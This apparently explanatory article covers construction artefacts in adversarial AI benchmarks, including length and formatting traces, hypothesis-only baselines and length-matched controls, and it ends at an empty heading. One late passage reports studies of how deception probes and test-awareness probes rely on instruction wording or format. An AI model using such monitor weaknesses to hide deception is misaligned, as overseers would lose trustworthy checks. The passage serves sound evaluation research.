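# Construction artefacts in adversarial benchmarks and how control subsets and human validation detect them

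## What a construction artefact is and how it creates a false difference in detectability

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks test whether a system notices mistakes, such as a false statement in a summary or a missing allergy in a medical note. These benchmarks need items with known mistakes, which their builders usually create by deliberately adding mistakes to correct items.

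A construction artefact is a feature of a test item that comes from how the builder made the item and not from the phenomenon that the benchmark should measure. For example, deleting a fact from a summary also makes the summary shorter. The shortness is an artefact, and a system that merely reacts to short summaries will look as if it notices missing facts. When a benchmark compares two kinds of mistake, each kind needs a different edit, and different edits tend to leave different artefacts. A difference between the artefacts can then be mistaken for a difference in how detectable the mistakes are.

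### Why builders edit sound items

An adversarial test set is a collection of items chosen or altered to expose a weakness. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) distinguishes two nearly opposite procedures. An adversarial example in the strict sense changes the input so that the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. A contrast set makes small changes that alter the correct answer, to test whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Tests of error detection mostly follow the contrast-set pattern, in which an edit (or perturbation) makes a correct summary wrong. The edit creates an omission if it removes content that should be present, and a commission if it adds wrong content or makes existing content wrong.

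Natural mistakes are hard to use for measuring detection because they come without an answer key. Real datasets of values mined from scientific papers don't label the wrong values, as *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) points out, so nobody can directly compute the share of them a detector finds. That paper instead used a synthetic literature with seven classes of planted error. Expert-written reference documents are not a reliable substitute for an answer key, since Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found material discrepancies in every clinical reference note they audited.

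Editing also gives the builder control over the errors. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) sorts tests of hallucination detection by where the errors come from. Hallucinations are fluent statements by a model that the evidence does not support. Natural errors resemble what happens in use, but their frequency and form are hard to control. Semi-natural errors are a model's own errors under conditions that invite them, such as a question without the context needed to answer it. Synthetic errors let the builder cover chosen types in equal numbers, but the result may reflect the construction procedure.

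Benchmark builders also control how hard the errors are to find, and this can distort the results. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy for the models, so Litvak began deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Every system missed the same seven errors in the final set, and all seven were omissions. Omissions may be harder to notice in general, or these may have been missed because Litvak introduced deletions to make the set harder. The design cannot separate these two explanations.

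Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve language models review hardware code. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 synthetic ones, each of which changed a single operator. Mahmud tentatively suggests that a swapped operator looks odd, while the real bugs (errors by code-writing models) sit in code that looks right. *DataTrace* (2026) compares planted faults in data systems with ten natural incidents and finds no overlap between the families of fault, although three models ranked in the same order on both. Three models and ten incidents are thin evidence, but they suggest that a planted set may rank systems correctly while misstating how often they fail.

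### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and pair AUC

A detector is whatever is being tested on its ability to catch errors. It can be a language model acting as judge, a trained classifier, a probe (a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity) or a person. The detectability of an error is how readily a given detector catches it. This depends on both the detector and the set of items, which is why Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. The detectability gap is the difference in how often a detector catches two classes of error.

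Three measures recur. The detection rate is the share of flawed items that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of untouched items that it flags. Pair AUC needs matched pairs, each consisting of a flawed item and its clean twin, the same item without the flaw. It is the share of pairs in which the detector ranks the flawed item as worse, with ties counted as half. (AUC stands for "area under the curve", a family of measures of how well a score separates two groups.) Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, use this formula, here with $c_i$ for the score of the clean twin in pair $i$ and $f_i$ for the score of the flawed item:

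$$\text{pair AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathbf{1}(c_i > f_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(c_i = f_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so a coin flip averages 0.5. Suppose a judge scores five pairs of summaries from 0 (bad) to 10 (good) and flags any summary that scores 5 or less.

| Pair | Flawed summary | Clean twin | Contribution to pair AUC |
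|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | ½ |
| 4 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

The judge flags three of the five flawed summaries (pairs 1, 3 and 5), a detection rate of 60%, and one of the five clean ones (pair 3), a false-alarm rate of 20%. Pair AUC is 3.5/5, or 0.70. In pair 2 the judge ranks the two summaries correctly but flags neither, which shows how a detector can have a respectable pair AUC and still miss most errors. Only the flags matter in ordinary use, because a summary then has no twin to be compared with.

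A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors while making 512 comments on ten papers, but nobody measured how many of the other comments were wrong. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports both rates for a system that turns questions into database queries. Using a confidence score, the system withheld 70–90% of the errors planted to test its judge-based checks. It also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the correct answers before anyone edited them to plant errors, so a good part of its apparent success did not depend on detecting those errors. It withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself.

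### Two routes from the edit to the verdict

The builder chooses a class of error, and the class determines the edit, so an omission requires cutting something and a commission requires writing something. The edit changes the phenomenon (a fact is now missing, or a statement is now false), but it also changes incidental features such as the length of the text or the smoothness of the surrounding sentences. The detector receives the whole text and may respond to the phenomenon or to the incidental features.

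Both routes start from the choice of class, so the incidental features vary with the class, and a comparison between classes picks up the effects of both. Statisticians call this confounding, and adding more items does not remove it. Using twenty thousand summaries instead of two hundred would give a much more precise estimate of the gap but would not help identify its cause.

Han and colleagues argue that, in tests of whether a set of passages contains a complete chain of evidence, every way of breaking the chain leaves a trace, and the ordinary score mixes the response to the break with the response to the trace. The flawed items alone are not enough to separate the two responses, because every flawed item has also been edited. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, address this problem for judges that look at images by comparing two kinds of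 edit. They take the rate at which a verdict changes after an edit that reverses the truth, and subtract the rate at which it changes after an edit that leaves the truth alone. The difference is a closer measure of the response to content.

Construction artefacts threaten construct validity, a term from psychological testing for how well a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and advised builders to measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". Just over half of the articles (53.4%) presented any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity.

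### A running example

In an invented example, a builder has 600 accurate summaries of news articles. The builder deletes a fact from 200 of them, adds a false fact to another 200 and leaves the last 200 unchanged. A language-model judge compares each summary with its article and labels the summary as faulty or not faulty.

| Summaries | Number | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact deleted (omission) | 200 | 100 | 50% |
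| False fact added (commission) | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Untouched | 200 | 40 | 20% |

The detectability gap is 30 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 4.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 21 to 39, so chance is a poor explanation. But the gap does not by itself show that the judge is much worse at noticing what is missing than at noticing what is false.

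But the two sets of summaries also differ in length, because deletions shorten the text and additions lengthen it. The added facts are more striking than the deleted ones, too. A typical addition says that a minister resigned, while a typical deletion removes the date of a meeting. There are five rival explanations, and each can be checked in its own way.

| Rival explanation | How it could produce the 30 points | Check that addresses it |
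|---|---|---|
| Length | The judge distrusts longer summaries, and the additions are longer. | Compare the classes on a length-matched control subset, where the items have the same length, or the same change in length, within a stated tolerance. |
| Salience | A resigning minister is more conspicuous than a missing date, whatever the class of error. | Compare the classes on a salience-matched control subset, where the altered content is equally conspicuous by a stated measure. |
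| Unnatural wording | The added sentences read oddly in their surroundings, and the judge reacts to the oddness. | Collect naturalness ratings from people who do not know which items the builder edited. |
| Wrong labels | Some "deleted" facts survive elsewhere in the summary, so the judge is right to pass it. | Have people check label validity, that is, whether each item really contains the error its label says it contains. |
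| General tendency to flag | The judge flags a great deal of text, and flags some kinds of edited text more than others. | Measure false alarms on untouched items and on edit-only controls, which have undergone the same kind of edit but keep their correct label. |

A control subset is a part of the test set that the builder chooses or constructs so that the compared classes match on a suspected confound. Before using one, the builder can test whether the items contain a usable artefact at all by running a partial-input baseline, which is a classifier that does not receive the information the task requires. If it scores above chance, the items contain an artefact. The hypothesis-only baselines in language-inference research are an example.

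Subtracting the 20% false-alarm rate from both detection rates leaves 30 and 60, which are still 30 points apart. A uniform tendency to flag text therefore cannot create a gap between the classes, although it does change the ratio, from 1.6 to 2. False alarms could explain the gap only if the judge flags one kind of edited text more readily than the other, whether or not it contains an error. Untouched summaries cannot show whether this happens, so the last row of the table also calls for edit-only controls, such as summaries with a true fact added.

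### Artefacts that inflate a gap and artefacts that hide one

An artefact inflates the gap when it makes the easier class easier or the harder class harder, as the striking additions in the running example probably do. It hides the gap when it has the opposite effect. Suppose the builder's deletions had left stranded words, such as a "however" with nothing to contrast, and the judge had flagged 75% of the deletions for that reason. The measured gap would have been 5 points, and the judge would have looked almost as good at detecting omissions as commissions. A builder who finds no gap therefore has as much reason to run the checks as one who finds a large gap. The direction of the effect can also depend on the judge. When additions make texts longer and deletions make them shorter, a judge that tends to flag long texts inflates the gap, while one that treats short texts as incomplete narrows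 it.

Both possibilities appear in *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models of that time an original document and an edited copy and asked what had changed. Three models found nearly all the lines inserted into poems and did far worse on deleted lines. However, the inserted lines came from Harry Potter, so they were out of place as well as new, which may explain some of the difference. In another experiment, a visible placeholder marked each deletion, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. A careless deletion that leaves a visible hole could have a similar but weaker effect, shrinking the gap between scores on insertions and deletions.

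Wrong labels can create an apparent difference in detectability where almost none exists. In Mahmud's hardware test, most models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one particular code generator, which looked like a blind spot. All of these apparent misses came from three modules that contained no logic error and had failed their test only because of how the simulator treats a delay statement. Without those modules, nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's bugs.

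An edit can also be too faint, which makes a capable detector look incapable. Khanbayov and Kurban report a judge that always preferred the sound reasoning to the corrupted reasoning when it saw the original image. When they edited the image so that the corrupted claim became true, the judge scored zero, as a judge that never looks at the image would. That result rests on 22 items, but the logic does not depend on the sample size, because a judge cannot change its verdict in response to an edit it does not detect. If one class of error gets fainter edits than another, the comparison between them will be distorted.

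False alarms can distort a comparison in either direction. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted two wrong entries in answer keys or deleted two right ones, then asked a model to repair the keys. On keys of synonyms, it caught 86% of the wrong entries and 57% of the missing ones, but it also removed entries from 65% of the keys that needed no repair and added entries to 84% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves +20 and −27 points, so the gap between wrong and missing entries grows from 29 points to about 48. On keys that followed a mechanical rule, the same subtraction turns 94% and 64% into +30 and +9 points. The gap shrinks from 31 points to 21, while the ratio between the two figures more than doubles. Chen and colleagues do not lead with that ratio because the interval around the 9 points includes zero.

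## How each way of editing leaves a trace, and how baselines find it

In the running example, deleting a fact shortened the summary and adding one lengthened it. Other edits have other side effects. The table lists the common ones, with features that a simple program can measure without interpreting the text.

| Edit | Usual trace | Feature that registers it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Shorter text, less overlap with the question or source, stranded connecting words | Word count, share of the question's words that appear in the text |
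| Substitution | An unexpected name or word in otherwise fluent text | Rarity of words and word pairs |
| Insertion | Longer text, a sentence off the surrounding topic or style | Word count, position and vocabulary of each sentence |
| Placeholder text | Very short text with identical wording in every item | Word count, exact repetition |
| Off-topic filler | Normal length but almost no overlap with the question | Share of the question's words that appear in the text |
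| Rewriting by a language model | Favourite phrases, different punctuation and line breaks | Word frequencies, formatting counts |

### Traces in real datasets

Some of the best-known measurements come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). For each premise in the Stanford corpus SNLI, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that must be true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that cannot be true (contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found signs that workers often wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word came from the premise in 8.8% of entailments, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose, such as "to catch a stick",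 which made them longer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

Deletion can also reduce the overlap between the passage and the question. If a question asks when a minister resigned and the builder cuts the sentence about the resignation, the passage loses the words it shared with the question. A detector that flags low overlap will flag this item without identifying what is missing.

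Substitution keeps the length almost constant, so its trace is usually a loss of fluency. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset whose builders made non-entailed sentences by replacing one word with another that is not a paraphrase of it. One result was "That is the way the system creations", which a classifier can reject without seeing the original. A classifier that received only the edited sentences was right 61.1% of the time, against 57.5% for always guessing the more common label. In another dataset, the builders added or removed an adjective in every hypothesis and then asked people for the labels. The same classifier did no better there than always guessing the more common label. This may be because sentences with either label had undergone the same kind of edit, although the dataset was also small and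 85% of its test items had one label.

Placeholders and off-topic filler are common in fact verification, where a system decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Benchmark builders need examples of insufficient evidence, and the easiest way to make them is to use a placeholder with no evidence or a passage about something else. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) measured both in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. Their placeholders averaged two tokens. Their off-topic passages averaged 182 tokens, so length revealed little, but these passages contained only 9% of the claim's words, compared with 48% for on-topic but insufficient passages.

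Language models leave traces of their own when they write or rewrite items. HaluEval QA, a test of hallucination detection, pairs correct answers with false ones written by a model. The false answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) separated the two with an AUC of 0.973 using six surface features, without the question or any reference text. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random pair of one correct and one false answer in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. A later benchmark, HaluBench, contains 10,000 items copied from HaluEval QA, so it has the same artefact.

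Formatting can show whether a human or a machine wrote a text even when the wording does not. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of human and machine-written scientific texts. In some of them, the human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, while the machine-written ones were unbroken blocks. In one collection, a rule that labelled a text human if it contained a double space was 99% accurate.

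### The hypothesis-only results

The standard check for such traces is the partial-input baseline, which became prominent in 2018 when two groups applied it to natural language inference. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the most common label.

Gururangan and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone and got 67.0% right on SNLI, where the most common label accounts for 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, the classifier got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35% for the most common label. Negative words such as "nobody" and "never" indicated contradictions, because adding a negation is a quick way to contradict something. "Cat" did too, probably because many of the original photographs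 showed dogs.

Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset that researchers had generated automatically from existing annotations, it scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system that used both sentences. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write hypotheses, but results on the other eight showed no clear pattern by construction method. Dataset builders therefore can't assume that an automatic method avoids artefacts.

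Gururangan and colleagues tested how far full systems depended on these clues by dividing each test set into items the hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. In SNLI, the best of three full systems scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of that drop may have another cause, since items with obvious wording may also be easier to reason about. Keeping only the second group does not remove all clues either. If a builder removes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly in entailments and neutral sentences, and becomes a clue to those labels.

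The problem persisted when language models replaced the crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the original SNLI instructions. Hypothesis-only classifiers reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on the resulting data, against 72% on the human-written data. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Other giveaway words came from the instructions. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses was more accurate on GPT-4's (88%) than on held-out human ones, so the model seems to have reproduced the crowd workers' habits in a more regular form. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may repeat themselves less, but the test takes little enough compute to run on any new batch.

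### Running the check on a new benchmark

In the running example, the builder withholds the article and trains a classifier to tell edited summaries from untouched ones using the summaries alone. Nobody can know that a summary omits or misstates a fact without comparing it with the article.

A classifier that reads the words can sometimes spot a false statement from general knowledge, which is not an artefact. Without seeing the article, for example, it could flag a summary in which the wrong country hosts the Olympics. It therefore helps to run a second baseline on surface features only, which cannot draw on such knowledge. Namjoo and colleagues used six: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the variety of the vocabulary. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used 27, including rates of punctuation, capital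 letters, digits and line breaks. The features should be chosen to fit the edits, so a builder who deletes sentences should include length and connecting words, and one who rewrites with a language model should include formatting.

A baseline can detect some traces, such as the overlap between a summary and its article, only if it receives both texts. Qiu and colleagues therefore measured overlap alongside length, sentence position and the source of each passage. Counting shared words requires the full input but no judgement about whether the evidence is sufficient.

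To check a gap in detectability between two classes of error, the builder should compare each class separately with untouched items. Suppose surface features separate the additions from the untouched summaries with an AUC of 0.80, but the deletions with an AUC of only 0.60. Artefacts then give a detector more help with additions than with deletions, so the 30-point gap is suspect. Training a classifier to tell the deletions from the additions is less informative, because length alone will usually separate them.

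The builder must split the data by source. In five-fold cross-validation, the builder divides the items into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. If one version of a summary is in the training data and another is in the test data, the classifier can learn about the test item from its near-copy. Namjoo and colleagues kept both answers to a question in the same fold, and Qiu and colleagues kept all versions of a claim together. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also grouped near-duplicate documents. This lowered a trained detector's score by only 0.005 in their data, but a builder can't know the size of the effect before trying it.

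The builder should decide what score will count as a problem before looking at the result. Namjoo and colleagues set a ceiling of 0.53 AUC when they cleaned TruthfulQA, a benchmark of true and false answers to questions about common misconceptions. They preferred AUC to accuracy because a classifier that always guesses the more common label gets high accuracy on an unbalanced dataset. The full set of 790 pairs scored 0.715. They then removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, until 476 pairs remained and the score was 0.528. To judge whether that differed from chance, they compared it with scores from randomly swapping the labels within pairs. About 5% of those scores were at least as high, so the remaining pattern was borderline detectable.

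An AUC ceiling of 0.53 would be too strict for the running example. With 200 edited and 200 untouched summaries, the AUC of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.029, so its AUC would exceed 0.53 roughly one time in seven. The builder would need a higher ceiling or more items.

A high score is worth checking to see which features produced it. When Namjoo and colleagues dropped the two negation features, the TruthfulQA score fell from 0.715 to 0.592, so most of the signal came from negation. Whether that is an artefact is debatable, because the questions concern misconceptions and the right answer to a misconception is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues treat it as a flaw because people use the benchmark as a general test of truthfulness. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found a clearer case. After they standardised spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes, the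 surface score on one collection of abstracts fell from 0.997 to 0.729. (Their score is macro-F1, an average over the classes of a measure that combines missed items and false alarms.) The same step changed almost nothing on seven other collections. Three of those were easy to separate because the humans and the models used words of different average length. That is a real difference in style, and removing it would remove part of the phenomenon being studied.

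A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because it means that this classifier did not separate the items using these features. Richer features might separate them, as might a pattern that appears only when the two texts are combined.

### Insufficient evidence in fact verification

Qiu and colleagues trained models on items with known traces to find out what the models learned. Their protocol, NEI-CAP, records how the builder made each "not enough information" item. The main experiments used SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence from research abstracts. The researchers kept the supported and refuted items comparable throughout and changed only how they constructed the insufficient evidence.

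| Family | Evidence given with the claim | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed marker saying that there is no evidence | 2 |
| Position-biased | Text from a predictable place in a document that does not settle the claim | about 22 |
| Off-topic | A passage belonging to an unrelated claim | 182 |
| Near-miss | A passage that keyword search ranks highly but that does not settle the claim | about 225 |
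| Cited | Text from a document cited for the claim, but not the part that settles it | about 210 |

The figures marked "about" follow from Qiu and colleagues' averages for whole test sets. Near-miss and cited passages resemble what a real search returns, and human annotators checked a sample of them. The other families of passages are deliberately easy.

The researchers trained DeBERTa, a mid-sized language model often used for classification, on one family at a time and tested it on all five. Each test set held 76 "supported", 40 "refuted" and 61 "not enough information" items. The scores below are F1 for the "not enough information" label, which is 1 when the model finds every such item without false alarms and 0 when it finds none. The last three rows come from models trained on mixtures.

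| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Off-topic | Near-miss | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Off-topic | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |
| The three easy families | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.379 | 0.273 |
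| Near-miss and cited | 0.754 | 0.729 | 0.694 | 0.662 | 0.652 |
| All five | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 |

The model trained on placeholders classified every placeholder correctly but no realistic case of insufficient evidence, scoring 1.000 and 0.000. The scores were the same for two other models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, and in all five training runs of each model. On the realistic items, the models put nearly all their probability on "supported" or "refuted".

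Length explains much of the pattern. The passages that do settle a claim average about 265 tokens, so a model that labelled every very short passage insufficient would do well on the placeholder and position-biased families and fail on the rest, which is almost exactly the first row of results. Qiu and colleagues also built 114 insufficient items, each about a sentence from the same document as the real evidence, with an average length of 24 tokens. The placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognised 90% of them, which fits the same explanation, but RoBERTa with the same training recognised 53% and SciBERT none. SciBERT may have learned the wording of the placeholder instead of its length, which would mean that models can learn different shortcuts from one artefact.

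A good score on insufficient items can also hide a failure on items with sufficient evidence. SciBERT trained on the position-biased family correctly labelled all 114 of these short passages as insufficient, but it gave almost everything that label. When the researchers paired the same claims with evidence that did settle them, it was right 0.6% of the time.

Training on the three easy families together left the scores on realistic evidence at 0.379 and 0.273, hardly different from training on off-topic passages alone. Adding the realistic families raised both scores to about 0.80, though the easy families stayed ten points higher. A single average would still depend on how many items of each kind the builder had included, so Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting each family's score separately and also the worst score.

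The effect occurs in a general-purpose chat model as well as in small classifiers. With no special training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.793 on realistic evidence, partly because it overused the label, giving it to 45% of items when the correct share was 34%. Fine-tuning on placeholders damaged this existing ability, lowering the model's score on realistic evidence to 0.054 while raising its placeholder score to 1.000. Fine-tuning on all five families gave 0.817 on realistic evidence, with the label used at the correct frequency.

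Smaller experiments on two Wikipedia-based datasets, FEVER and HoVer, showed the same fall from 1.000 to 0.000. HoVer is closer to the running example because its builders made the realistic items by deleting one of the several facts each claim needs. A model trained on these items scored 0.835 on others of the same kind, while the model trained on placeholders detected none of them.

### Whether the detector uses the artefact

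A surface baseline shows that the items contain a clue, but a given detector may ignore that clue or be unable to register it. Testing whether the detector uses the clue requires changing it and checking whether the detector's answers change.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped machine-written abstracts so that their line breaks resembled those of the human ones, without changing a word. For comparison, they also re-wrapped the same abstracts in the machine style. One public detector, trained on a different dataset, reversed between 42% and 58% of its correct decisions beyond what the comparison edit caused. A second detector, RADAR, showed almost no average change in score on the same abstracts, so only the first depended on the line-break artefact.

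Some detectors cannot use the clue because their tokeniser, the program that divides text into units, discards it. DeBERTa, whose tokeniser discards line breaks, scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when trained on the three collections of abstracts with the line-break artefact. RoBERTa, whose tokeniser keeps line breaks, scored above 0.99. On four collections without the artefact, the same RoBERTa models did no better than giving every text the same label, so their higher scores on these benchmarks do not show that RoBERTa is better at recognising machine-written text.

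The surface baseline is still a useful warning. Across the ten collections, its score correlated strongly with one detector's dependence on formatting (a rank correlation of 0.94), but it did not predict trained detectors' performance on other benchmarks. Ten collections are too few to estimate either relationship precisely.

Reversing a clue is another way to test whether a classifier relies on it. Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new question pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and length typical of true answers in TruthfulQA. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, and reliance on the clues again varied from model to model. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer 27% of the time after training on the full benchmark, well below chance, and 45% after training on the cleaned version. The one built on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored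 about 58% with either training set.

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for this kind of dependence in a language model trained on synthetic data and did not find it. The dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, consists of multiple-choice questions made by hiding a passage of real text and asking a language model to invent wrong replacements, so the right answer is always real text and the wrong ones are always synthetic. Five surface features separated the two only weakly, with an AUC of 0.562 over 315,499 options.

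For computer code the AUC was 0.416, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Xin inspected ten code items and found that each wrong answer was the right one with a single token changed, such as "<" to ">". This similarity explains why the features barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it should produce a score near 0.5. The way the data was split into training and test sets may explain the lower score. If options from one question fell into both sets, a right answer in the test set would have had near-copies labelled "wrong" in the training set, which would push the score below chance. The simpler of Xin's two classifiers, which is less able to memorise individual items, scored 0.503.

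Xin then trained one copy of a small model on the original data and another, the control, on a version in which every option had been rewritten in the same way, which removed the difference in origin. Both copies answered rewritten test questions, first as they were and then with one original wrong answer put back. A model that relied on the artefact should lose accuracy when the original option returns. The copy trained on the original data lost 2.1 points and the control lost 2.7, so training on data with the artefact did not make the model rely on it more.

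This is weak evidence that the artefact is harmless. Training lasted only 60 steps, with one run per copy. The two copies scored 21% and 23% on the rewritten questions, while guessing gives 25%. A model that cannot do the task has little accuracy to lose. With 900 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The test is also hard to interpret because the restored option is machine-written, so a model that had learned to prefer human text would have no clear reason to choose it. The design is worth repeating with a larger model and longer training.

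Probes that monitor AI systems for deception face the same problem, because researchers usually produce the deceptive examples by instructing a model to deceive, so the instruction predicts the label. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the ordinary set-up, truthful answers followed a neutral instruction and false ones followed an instruction to play the character. Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 (AUC) on Llama 3.3 70B. When both kinds of answer followed the character instruction, so that it no longer predicted the label, one probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328, while two others barely changed.

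Other things changed along with the shared instruction. A true answer from a flat-earther is also improbable and disobedient, and the probes might have responded to either property. A separate test supports disobedience as part of the explanation. When the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, seven of the eight probes scored below chance, and the eighth tends to give inverted scores anyway. A new probe, trained partly on correct answers that disobeyed instructions, scored 0.976 with the shared instruction. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the same concern about deception probes that flag honest text containing villainous characters or high-stakes vocabulary.

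Format has a similar effect on probes for test-awareness, a model's ability to tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real user requests, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, matched the two sets on length and trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way. A language model then rewrote user requests as benchmark-style questions, and the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than the tone.

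When Devbunova trained a probe on data in which layout no longer predicted the label, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. This does not establish that it had found real test-awareness. A language model had rewritten all the benchmark-style user requests in its training data but not the genuine benchmark questions, so the probe could have learned to recognise the rewriter's style. The 94.5% is firmer evidence that the usual probe depends on format, though it comes from one small model, and a user request recast as a multiple-choice question is arguably no longer an ordinary request.

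## Matching the compared items on length and amount of editing

Length is usually the first artefact to control, because most edits change it and any detector that reads the text can detect the change. Length also tends to correlate with naturally occurring errors, so a detector may have learned to rely on it before it is tested on the benchmark.

### Why length is the first suspect

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated hallucination detectors on answers from two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to questions from NQ-Open (3,610 real Google searches), TriviaQA (3,842 trivia questions) and SQuAD (4,150 questions). It compared published detectors, including semantic entropy, perplexity and Eigenscore, with baselines that used only length. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers disagree. Perplexity measures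 how improbable an answer is according to the model that produced it, and Eigenscore checks for inconsistency in the model's internal activity. The baselines used the length of one answer, the mean length of several sampled answers, or the variation among those lengths. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers by comparing each one with a reference.

The table gives the average AUC over the three datasets when the models had first seen five example answers.

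| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Mean length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For Mistral, mean length beat every published method except semantic entropy. For Llama, variation in length came within about 0.03 of the best method. Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so length may explain much of its success. Length did somewhat worse without the example answers. Mean length then averaged 0.680 for Llama and 0.645 for Mistral, compared with 0.760 and 0.712 for semantic entropy.

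Some of the length signal may come from refusals, which counted as hallucinations and are probably longer than a typical answer of a few words. With the example answers, Llama declined to answer 692 NQ-Open questions and 924 SQuAD questions, about a fifth of each set.

The labels can also depend on length. Many earlier evaluations used a measure called ROUGE and labelled an answer wrong if it shared too few words with the reference. A correct but wordy answer fails this test, and answers of more than 100 tokens always failed it. With ROUGE labels and no example answers, the length of a single Mistral answer, used as a detector, scored 0.908, higher than any published detector. With GPT-4o mini's labels for the same answers, it scored 0.644.

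Datasets that pair sound and hallucinated answers can have the same weakness. In 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models that interpret chest X-rays, response length predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.782 overall, but 0.449 on narrow questions, where all the responses were short. A detector that relies on length can therefore do well on one benchmark and fail on another.

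### Choosing the quantity to match

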